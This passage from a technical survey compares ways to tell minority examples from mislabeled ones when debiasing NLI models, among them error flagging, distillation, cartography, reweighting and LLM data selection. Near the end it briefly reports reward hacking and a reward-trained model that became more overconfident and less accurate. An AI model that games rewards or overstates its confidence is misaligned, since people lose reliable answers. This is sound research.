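| Between 2 and 5 of 8 err | 14% | 62% | 0.6% | 37% | 1% |

Requiring five errors removes almost all ordinary examples, but it keeps nearly every mislabeled example and only 17% of minority examples. Mislabeled examples therefore make up a larger share of the flagged set than under the any-error rule, which lets in more ordinary examples.

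This dataset has five minority examples for every mislabeled one. Changing the number of errors required to flag an example cannot improve on that ratio, because mislabeled examples are always more likely to reach the minimum. The any-error rule comes closest, at 4.9 to 1. Compared with a single detector, it gives minority examples about the same share of the next training set (19% instead of 20%) and nearly halves the share of mislabeled ones. Recall and precision for minority examples do not show this advantage of DMU's rule.

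Adding a maximum number of errors works much better, as the last row shows, because most mislabeled examples are misclassified by more than five models. But this depends on the models making independent errors. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models all missed the same 526 MNLI pairs, so a maximum would exclude all of them, including both pairs with doubtful labels and good minority examples for the word-overlap shortcut.

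### Deleting the examples that models get wrong

Brodley and Friedl, who began this work in 1996, use the same signal to delete examples. Their majority filter deletes an example if more than half of the classifiers get it wrong, and their consensus filter deletes it only if all of them do.

They tested the filters on satellite data, where the task is to name the type of land cover. Labels in this field are unreliable, and three existing maps agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land. Brodley and Friedl added further errors by swapping labels between similar classes, such as grassland and wooded grassland. With 435 of the 3,063 training labels corrupted, the three classifiers gave these results:

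| Filter | Examples deleted | Corrupted labels among them | Corrupted labels found | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | | 76.5% |
| Majority | 895 | 40% | 82% | 85.0% |
| Consensus | 446 | 57% | 58% | 82.8% |

The accuracy is for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which reached 87.3% without added errors. As in the worked example, the stricter rule flags a set with a higher share of wrong labels. The majority filter still gave better accuracy, although most of the examples it deleted had not been corrupted. Brodley and Friedl conclude that keeping mislabelled examples did more harm on these datasets than discarding correctly labelled ones.

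Brodley and Friedl's data on bush fires show how a filter can raise average accuracy while deleting nearly all the minority examples. The task was to predict whether a day had no fire or a fire of one of seven degrees of severity. The majority filter kept only 49 of the 972 training days with a fire. After filtering, a decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, but always predicting "no fire" would have scored about 70%. They suspect that the severity labels were too subjective or the measurements too uninformative for any filter to be accurate.

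They also suggest correcting a label when all the classifiers agree on a different one. For minority examples this could be worse than deletion, because if every classifier follows the shortcut, the correction turns a counterexample into another example that supports the shortcut.

Agreement does not guarantee a correct label either. When Stacey and colleagues had a language model write new NLI pairs, they collected eight predictions for each pair and kept only pairs on which all eight agreed. They then checked by hand and found wrong labels on 12% of the more complex pairs that remained.

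### Ambiguous or mislabeled?

Instead of counting errors at one point, one can watch how a model's predictions change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability of the given label after each of E passes through the data. They call its mean the confidence and its standard deviation the variability:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

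Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Those with high variability are ambiguous to the model, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn. The hard-to-learn examples often turned out to be mislabeled.

To test whether confidence scores can reveal mislabelled examples, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences in which a model must choose the right word for a gap. After retraining, the model's confidence on the flipped examples fell to a low level. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly on a small test set. However, they had flipped only examples that were easy to learn, which made the task easier.

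They then applied the classifier to SNLI, and it marked about 15,000 of 500,000 pairs as mislabeled. Two authors relabeled 50 of these pairs and 50 others without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the marked pairs to be mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others.

The same measures can also help choose training data. Each score below is the best of three runs of RoBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI or on a third of it. The diagnostic set tests various kinds of reasoning on sentences from outside SNLI.

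| Training data | SNLI test set | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% |
| Hardest third to learn | 91.8% | 62.0% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% |

Training on the ambiguous third gave the best results on both tests, but training on the hardest third also beat training on a random third. Wrong labels probably did limited damage in the hardest third because the 15,000 suspicious pairs make up only 8% of its about 180,000 SNLI pairs. They would make up a much larger share of a smaller flagged set.

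These measures may still confuse minority examples with mislabeled ones, especially if training is short. Suppose the probability of the given label over four passes is 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 for a minority example, and 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 for a mislabeled one. The two look identical until the fourth pass, when the variability is 0.23 for the minority example and 0.025 for the mislabeled one. BERT needed about ten passes to level off on Tu and colleagues' minority pairs, so a few passes may not be enough to distinguish minority examples from mislabeled ones.

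Fazla and Hashemi prove that this confusion is built into early training, using a simplified model of a network. If a share α of examples fits the shortcut, and the shortcut and the real feature have strengths β_s and β_c, their condition is

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

When it holds, the expected loss is above log 2 on every minority example and below log 2 on every majority example for some time, no matter how clear the real feature is. They argue that this affects every score that rises with the loss, including the area under the margin, which other researchers have used to find mislabeled examples.

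### Choosing uncertain examples instead of errors

One remedy is to ignore the label when choosing examples. Stacey and colleagues picked the pairs whose predicted probabilities had the highest entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_c p_{i,c} \log p_{i,c}$$

SNLI labels the pair about the skier on the ramp neutral, although the model predicted entailment with 98% confidence. If the other two labels get 1% each, the entropy is 0.11, which is too low for this method to select the pair. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give 0.86, close to the maximum of 1.10. About a third of the pairs chosen this way were also in the misclassified set, but the rate of wrong labels among the chosen pairs was less than half that of the misclassified set. Unlike the misclassified pairs, the uncertain pairs also improved accuracy on difficult test sets.

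But entropy also leaves out minority examples that the model gets confidently wrong, and these may be the most useful ones when the detector is weak. When Sanh and colleagues sorted TinyBERT's most confident errors, 86% fit one of two well-known shortcuts. Confident errors therefore seem to point to shortcuts in a weak model and to wrong labels in a strong one, so uncertainty is a better replacement for errors when the detector is strong.

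### Letting the teacher overrule the label

DMU still uses errors to flag examples, but the student then learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of the label. Stacey and Rei compared these two kinds of training target on about 48,000 machine-generated sentence pairs with unreliable labels. When TinyBERT trained on the labels, its accuracy on mismatched MNLI fell from 55.5% to 46.5%. When it learned from BERT's predictions on the same pairs, its accuracy rose to 59.9%, compared with 57.7% for distillation without those pairs.

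DMU treats the teacher as unhelpful on an example, and skips it, when the teacher gives the example's label a lower probability than the student does. If the label is wrong, this can throw away a correct target. Suppose a pair is truly an entailment but is labelled neutral, and the teacher gives entailment 0.97 and neutral 0.02. If the student gives neutral 0.08, DMU skips the pair. If the student gives neutral 0.01, DMU keeps it, and the student learns the teacher's correct answer.

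The main risk is still that the teacher has memorised wrong labels. Suppose 17% of TinyBERT's flagged pairs are mislabelled and the teacher has memorised a quarter of those labels. About 4% of the flagged pairs would then have harmful targets, compared with 17% if the student trained on the original labels. Deliberately flipping some training labels would show what share of wrong labels the teacher memorises.

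### Reweighting designed for wrong labels

Jo and colleagues' method, *POTER*, compares the training data with a reference set of validation examples that have trusted labels and known groups, without using errors or losses. In most of their experiments, the reference set contains only minority examples.

The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the total weight of one set of points onto another. The cost of moving weight between two images is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network, and weight can move only between images with the same label. The solution gives each training image a value f_i, which indicates how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight. The value is low for images that resemble the reference set and are not already too common. The training weights are

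$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds. Its features differ from theirs, so f_i is high and the weight is low. On the original Waterbirds data, waterbirds on land get about 10 times the average weight and landbirds on land about 0.3 times.

The table shows worst-group accuracy after random label flips. *KNN-RAD* first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbors, and *END* upsamples examples based on uncertainty instead of error.

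| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | CelebA, no flips | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

When 30% of the Waterbirds labels are flipped, JTT's accuracy falls far below chance. About 1,440 images then have the wrong label, compared with only about 260 images that JTT's detector flagged in the original data. If the detector flags most of the mislabeled images and JTT makes 100 copies of each, the second model trains mainly on reversed labels and learns to give the opposite answer.

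END loses only one point on Waterbirds, which supports using uncertainty, but it starts eight points below POTER. Jo and colleagues took the scores for JTT and END from the END paper, so small differences between these and the other rows mean little. On CelebA with 30% of labels flipped, END and POTER are nearly tied.

Wrong labels do more damage when they are mainly on minority examples. When 60% of the minority labels in Waterbirds were flipped and all others were left unchanged, KNN-RAD scored 7.5% and POTER scored 78.3%. Real annotators may well make such errors, for example by judging a bird partly by its background.

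POTER's advantage depends on the reference set. The Waterbirds validation data contain 599 minority images, more than twice as many as the training set, though POTER scored 89.8% on the original data with about 60. For random flips, Jo and colleagues used a different reference set, with equal numbers of majority and minority examples in each class. Someone who didn't know what kind of errors their data contained would have to choose between the two. On CivilComments, the only text dataset in the comparison, POTER and KNN-RAD scored about the same with 30% of labels flipped (63.1% and 62.9%).

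*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a small trusted set. It estimates how giving a training example more weight would change the model's loss on that set, and sets the weights accordingly. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong, and most correctly labeled minority examples still got higher weights than the others. The paper therefore recommends spending more of a limited label-checking budget on the trusted set.

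## Does the gain carry over to new domains and to large language models?

DMU's large gain on SNLI-hard does not carry over to other kinds of text. Stacey and Rei also tested their SNLI-trained students on MNLI's ten genres. Each cell gives accuracy on matched MNLI, then mismatched MNLI, averaged over ten seeds. The generated text is machine-written sentence pairs in the style of other genres.

| Teacher and student | Plain distillation | DMU | Generated text | DMU and generated text |
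|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TinyBERT | 55.82%, 57.69% | 54.08%, 55.86% | 57.17%, 59.94% | 56.54%, 59.01% |
| DeBERTa, TinyBERT | 55.90%, 57.67% | 53.00%, 54.45% | 57.51%, 60.07% | 56.51%, 58.94% |
| DeBERTa, BERT | 75.61%, 75.21% | 75.55%, 75.05% | 77.41%, 77.05% | 77.41%, 76.72% |

With BERT as the teacher, DMU lowers TinyBERT's score by 1.7 points on matched MNLI and 1.8 on mismatched. The drop on matched MNLI erases the entire gain from distillation over ordinary fine-tuning, which scores 54.24%. With DeBERTa as the teacher, the drops are 2.9 and 3.2 points. When the student is BERT, the drop is at most 0.2 points, which could be chance.

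These losses resemble those on the easy SNLI pairs, where DMU lowered scores by about 3, 4 and 0 points for the same three combinations. The wording of the hypothesis gives away some of the labels in MNLI too, so a small student that relies less on that wording gets fewer of these pairs right. DMU may still help on the MNLI pairs where the wording suggests the wrong label, but Stacey and Rei do not report those separately.

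### Why new weights cannot supply missing text

Reweighting can make one dataset resemble another only if it already contains the right examples. If p is the distribution of the training data and q is the distribution of the data where the model will be used, the expected loss on the new data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\ell(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

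This holds only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. SNLI-hard roughly meets the condition. About a third of SNLI pairs are hard, so tripling their weight and giving the rest none would produce a mix like that of SNLI-hard. But a sentence like those in the 9/11 Commission report has practically no chance of appearing among SNLI's photo captions. No finite weight can make up for that, because training on six copies of a caption doesn't teach the student the vocabulary of government reports.

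Reweighting could still help on new text if a model learned something general from the repeated captions, such as tracking who did what to whom, but the evidence for this is weak. Stacey and Rei list results from earlier work in which researchers trained BERT on SNLI using a product of experts and a related reweighting method. Average MNLI accuracy fell by 0.6 and 0.4 points, even though they had tuned both methods on MNLI.

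### Several teachers and text from other genres

Averaging several teachers does raise accuracy on MNLI, by a small amount. To test this, Stacey and Rei gave the student and the teachers the same architecture. They fine-tuned eight models, took the one with the best validation accuracy as the student, and used the other seven as teachers. Each cell again shows matched and then mismatched MNLI:

| Training | BERT | DeBERTa |
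|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.97%, 75.01% | 84.56%, 84.78% |
| One teacher | 75.50%, 75.42% | 84.83%, 85.24% |
| Seven teachers | 75.98%, 75.90% | 85.29%, 85.52% |
| One teacher and generated text | 75.86%, 75.77% | 85.20%, 85.68% |
| Seven teachers and generated text | 76.45%, 76.42% | 85.77%, 86.18% |

Going from one teacher to seven adds 0.3 to 0.5 points, and all four gains are statistically significant. One reason to expect a gain is that averaging cancels some of the teachers' individual errors. If y is 1 for the true label and q_i is the probability that teacher i gives it, then

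$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i}(q_i - y)^2 = (\bar q - y)^2 + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i}(q_i - \bar q)^2$$

Suppose three teachers assign the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average squared error is 0.22, while the squared error of their mean prediction, 0.6, is 0.16. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of their predictions. Averaging therefore helps more when the teachers disagree more, but it cannot remove an error they all share.

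The generated text covers genres that SNLI lacks. Stacey and Rei asked a GPT-3 model to write extracts from sources such as a magazine article or a travel guide, without showing it any MNLI text. They then asked it to write a hypothesis for each label, giving it three SNLI pairs as examples each time. This produced 47,955 pairs in the style of four of MNLI's five matched genres, leaving out telephone conversations. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for these pairs. Generating all the text for the experiments cost about $100.

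For TinyBERT with a BERT teacher, the generated text adds 1.4 points on matched MNLI and 2.3 on mismatched, so the gain is larger on the genres that the text did not imitate. Part of this difference may be due to the lack of telephone conversations in the generated text, since they count towards the matched score. But the larger gain on mismatched genres also suggests that variety matters more than imitating a particular genre. The approach also works in the other direction. When Stacey and Rei trained on MNLI and added text in the style of photo captions, accuracy on SNLI rose from 55.9% to 57.9%.

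Combining the generated text with DMU gives TinyBERT nearly all of the benefit on SNLI-hard without the loss on MNLI. With the BERT teacher, the combination beats plain distillation by 6.0 points on SNLI-hard, 0.7 on matched MNLI and 1.3 on mismatched MNLI. Adding DMU to the generated text still lowers MNLI scores, but by less than DMU does without the generated text. On mismatched MNLI, the drop shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.9 with the BERT teacher, and from 3.2 to 1.1 with the DeBERTa teacher.

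All of these effects are small compared with that of choosing a better model. After ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI, TinyBERT scores 55.5% on mismatched MNLI, BERT 75.0% and DeBERTa 84.8%.

### Replacing some of a language model's training data

Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned three commercial language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R. They used only 10,000 SNLI pairs for each, but trained the encoders (models such as BERT that turn text into a vector for classification) on all 550,000.

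The tests covered eleven datasets from outside SNLI. The harder group contains the six on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%. They include three rounds of ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models, and COPA-NLI, where the task is to judge which of two causes or effects is more likely. The easier group includes both halves of MNLI and a set of science questions.

| Model | SNLI | Harder sets | Easier sets |
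|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Command R | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. The results on the harder test sets support this strongly, since large language models lead DeBERTa-large there by 11 to 17 points, but on the easier sets GPT-4o-mini only matches it. The paper acknowledges that the language models may have seen some of the test sets during pretraining. Still, a method that improves TinyBERT by a few points now has to be compared with models that perform far better to begin with.

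Fine-tuning also made the language models less accurate on the harder sets. GPT-4o-mini fell 5 points from 64.8%, and Gemini fell 11 points from 76.9%. The comparison is not quite even, because the original models saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step before answering. When Stacey and colleagues raised the number of SNLI training pairs from 5,000 to 20,000, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI rose by 0.6 points, but its accuracy on the easier outside sets fell from 81.0% to 79.2%.

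They then tried to reduce the loss by changing which pairs the model trained on. The number of pairs stayed at 10,000. From another 10,000 SNLI pairs they selected up to 500 for each label, and these replaced randomly chosen pairs with the same labels. So at most 15% of the training data changed. The scores are averages over five fine-tuning runs of GPT-4o-mini:

| Replacement pairs | SNLI | Harder sets | Easier sets |
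|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47% | 59.62% | 79.63% |
| Random | 92.55% | 59.51% | 79.16% |
| Misclassified | 92.32% | 59.39% | 78.62% |
| Rated most difficult | 92.66% | 60.46% | 79.92% |
| Most uncertain predictions | 92.80% | 61.07% | 80.28% |
| Several hypotheses joined into one | 92.56% | 60.77% | 78.93% |
| Generated, short and simple | 92.47% | 58.81% | 83.29% |
| Generated, long and complex | 92.26% | 60.87% | 82.24% |

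The misclassified pairs, which are the closest to JTT's flagged set, did not help on either group. Stacey and colleagues blame wrong labels, which made up 54% of these pairs and 24% of the uncertain ones in their hand check. But the number of useful pairs may matter as much. At an error rate of about 7.5%, the 10,000 candidates would contain only about 750 misclassified pairs, about 400 with wrong labels and 350 with correct ones. A full set of 1,500 uncertain pairs would include about 360 with wrong labels and 1,140 with correct ones. The two training sets would have almost equal numbers of wrong labels, but the uncertain set would have about three times as many correctly labeled difficult pairs.

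Stacey and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from uncertain pairs only when they used 20 seeds, and the gain was then smaller, with 60.51% against 59.57% on the harder sets. Most of it came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Accuracy changed by less than one point on each of the other five sets. COPA-NLI has two labels, so the baseline's 56% was close to chance. However, when they trained on MNLI instead, uncertain pairs raised accuracy on the harder sets by 1.4 points over five seeds, with gains of about two points on all three rounds of ANLI and none on COPA-NLI. So the benefit is probably real, but it depends on the training data and the test set.

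The generated pairs were the only replacements that clearly helped on the easier sets. Pairs in the style of MNLI's genres did no better on MNLI than pairs from unrelated genres, which again suggests that the benefit comes from variety. Short generated pairs no longer helped when the original training data was MNLI, which already covers several genres. This is consistent with the generated text helping by supplying content that SNLI lacks.

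This study used a single model's errors and uncertainty to select pairs, then trained that model on their labels, so it does not test ensemble detection or DMU.

### Difficult examples or broad coverage?

More recently, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) also found, in *Rethinking Data Selection*, that difficulty is a poor guide to choosing fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two open language models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on between 1% and 75% of three question-answering datasets. They compared random selection with five difficulty scores, including the confidence and variability measures of Swayamdipta and colleagues. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best.

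They attribute this to difficult examples coming from a narrow part of the data. To measure this, they cluster the training examples by the model's internal representations and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the cluster shares in the full data and in the selection. If four clusters each hold 25% of the data and a selection takes 70% from one cluster and 10% from each of the others, the divergence is 0.11.

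Across methods and selection sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the correlation partly reflects selection size. A selection of 75% of the data will usually have both low divergence and high accuracy. Pandia and colleagues do not claim to have shown that better coverage causes higher accuracy.

A more direct test is their own selection method, which makes many small clusters and takes one random example from each. On the question-answering datasets it was about as good as random selection. They also tested it with OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instructions. Here are the results on a knowledge test (MMLU), a reasoning test (BBH) and a programming test (HumanEval):

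| Selection | MMLU, 5% of data | BBH, 1% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity (least predictable text) | 61.0 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Highest variability | 61.8 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
| Lowest confidence | 61.6 | 45.2 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 61.2 | 47.4 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| One from each cluster | 62.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| All data | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

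Choosing examples by difficulty hurt most when the selection was very small. With 5% of the data or more, the methods differed little on BBH. Taking the most difficult example from each cluster instead of a random one did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

These results are evidence against training on difficult examples alone. They are less relevant to DMU, which never drops a whole region of the data. Adding copies of difficult examples to a full fine-tuning set would test DMU more directly.

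### Disagreement as a way to choose data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, combine coverage with a kind of disagreement. They have one model write five answers to each instruction and turn each answer into a vector of length one. If μ is the mean of the five vectors and γ₁ is the largest of the eigenvalues γ_j, which measure how much the answers vary in each direction, the score is

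$$s = 0.6\,\big(1 - \|\mu\|^2\big) + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}\right)$$

The first term measures how far apart the answers are, and the second is high if they vary in many directions. Five answers at right angles to one another score 0.78. If three answers are identical, and the other two match each other but are at right angles to the first three, the score is only 0.29 because all the variation lies in one direction. When a classifier ensemble splits between two labels, that is often a good sign of a minority example, but this score is lower for such a split than for scattered answers.

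Li, Wang and colleagues divide the instructions into 1,000 clusters and take the highest-scoring ones from each cluster, in proportion to its size. They compared selections of 10,000 examples from each of three instruction collections, using two models, and their method had the highest average score in all six cases. With instructions from the Alpaca-GPT4 collection, Llama 3 8B scored 50.9 using their method, 49.4 using the best competing method and 46.1 using random selection.

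However, the method is sensitive to its settings. The score of 50.9 fell to 46.2 with 500 clusters and 45.9 with 2,000, about the same as random selection. Using either term of the selection score alone gave less than 44. These tests used the same benchmarks as the main comparison, so choosing the settings may have inflated that result. The other five cases used the same settings and also showed gains, which makes the method more credible.

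It also matters whether different models would select the same data. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on data selected by Llama, it scored 68.6, compared with 69.1 on data it had selected itself. The reverse swap lowered Llama's score by 0.7 points. *InstructDiff*, which selects data by comparing a model before and after a short round of training, found much less agreement. Models from the same family shared 60–64% of their selections, and models from different families shared only 15–20%. Models from different families would therefore make a more varied ensemble, but most of them would rarely select the same example.

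Disagreement between a strong and a weak model could help separate difficult examples from faulty ones. *QAQ* (2026) gives every example in a set of machine-written programming instructions two ranks between 0 and 1, according to how well the question and answer fit together in the judgment of each model. It then keeps the 25% with the largest difference,

$$\text{Diff} = r_{\text{strong}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

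An example ranked 0.8 by the strong model and 0.2 by the weak one has a difference of 0.6. A faulty example that both rank at 0.1 has a difference of zero, as does an easy one that both rank at 0.9. The reasoning is that a high rank from the strong model suggests the example is valid, and a low rank from the weak model suggests there is something to learn from it. DMU similarly combines two models, with a student's error flagging an example and the teacher then determining whether it counts.

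The combination works only if the stronger model is better on the examples in question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses one language model to check another's answers without labels. The disagreement signal was generally useful, even between models of the same size from different families. But on trivia questions where the checking model was only one percentage point more accurate, the signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

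### Disagreement among judges

Language models also learn from preferences, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), where each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. People or other models have to judge the pairs, so judging only the informative ones would save effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested this in repeated rounds, in which the model wrote new answers, a judge compared a fixed number of pairs, and the model trained on the results. One selector, which used the model's uncertainty and then preferred pairs with a large difference in estimated reward, had trouble beating random choice.

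*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out a protocol for an ensemble of judges. All the judges score the same answers, and the protocol uses a separate set of examples to put their scores on a common scale. The prompts with the most disagreement are then used for training, and the average score determines which answer counts as better. The protocol includes two control groups of the same size. One is selected without regard to disagreement. The other has the same distribution of average scores as the disagreement group, because judges may disagree most on prompts that are just hard. Stacey and Rei's experiments have no such matched control, so adding one would help show whether an ensemble finds minority examples or only more difficult ones.

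*SP^2DPO* (2026) suggests the opposite use of disagreement, giving a pair less influence if a model's assessment of it changes with the wording of the request. One option is to multiply the pair's influence by 1/(1 + λu), where u measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the effect. With λ = 1, a disagreement of 1 halves the pair's influence. The paper offers this as an option for noisy data and does not evaluate it fully. Either use can be reasonable, depending on whether the judges disagree because a pair is instructive or because it has no clear answer.

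### Swapping one shortcut for another

A method that weakens one shortcut may strengthen another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six datasets with two known shortcuts each. They trained BERT to avoid one shortcut and treated the other as hidden. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether two sentences differ by a synonym or an antonym, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness". Replacing "hate" with "like" or "love" revealed the label, and so did whether the two sentences began with the same added phrase.

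The table shows results for their three datasets in English when they reweighted the training examples. For each shortcut, 0.5 means the model's predictions are unrelated to it, and 1 means they always follow it. The last column shows accuracy on examples with neither shortcut.

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
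| Logical statements | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Commonsense pronouns | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Testing only the targeted shortcut would make reweighting look like a complete success, even though the model had only switched to another shortcut. As in DPR, examples that the targeted shortcut predicts well get low weights, so they almost disappear from training. The hidden shortcut is just as common in the remaining examples, so it becomes the easiest pattern left to learn.

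Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six datasets. A third method, which makes the model less confident on examples that fit the targeted shortcut, did so in only three, but it was less effective against the targeted shortcut. Models trained with reweighting or the product of experts relied more on the hidden shortcut as Ravichander and colleagues added more wrong labels. On the pronoun task, accuracy stayed near chance even when the targeted shortcut was the only one in the data, so removing shortcuts does not help if the model cannot learn the task.

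These datasets are artificial, and their shortcuts are unusually strong. DMU also differs in that it doesn't target a named shortcut. Its flagged set should contain counterexamples to every shortcut the detector follows, which for TinyBERT includes at least negation and word overlap. But it would not counter a shortcut the detector has not learned. An ensemble whose members follow different shortcuts could cover more of them, though nobody has tested this with datasets like these. Broader coverage may be a better reason to use several detectors than the half point DMU gained from them on SNLI-hard.

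The same problem occurs when language models learn from a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. Reward models often favor long answers, so *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) subtracted a penalty for length while training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Its confidence and accuracy did not change when it was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout, so a multiple-choice test would have missed the harm.

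Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a bias was removed or only moved elsewhere. A model trained on the corrected reward writes new answers, and the new bias may appear only in those. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring several traits at once, including length, confidence and flattery.
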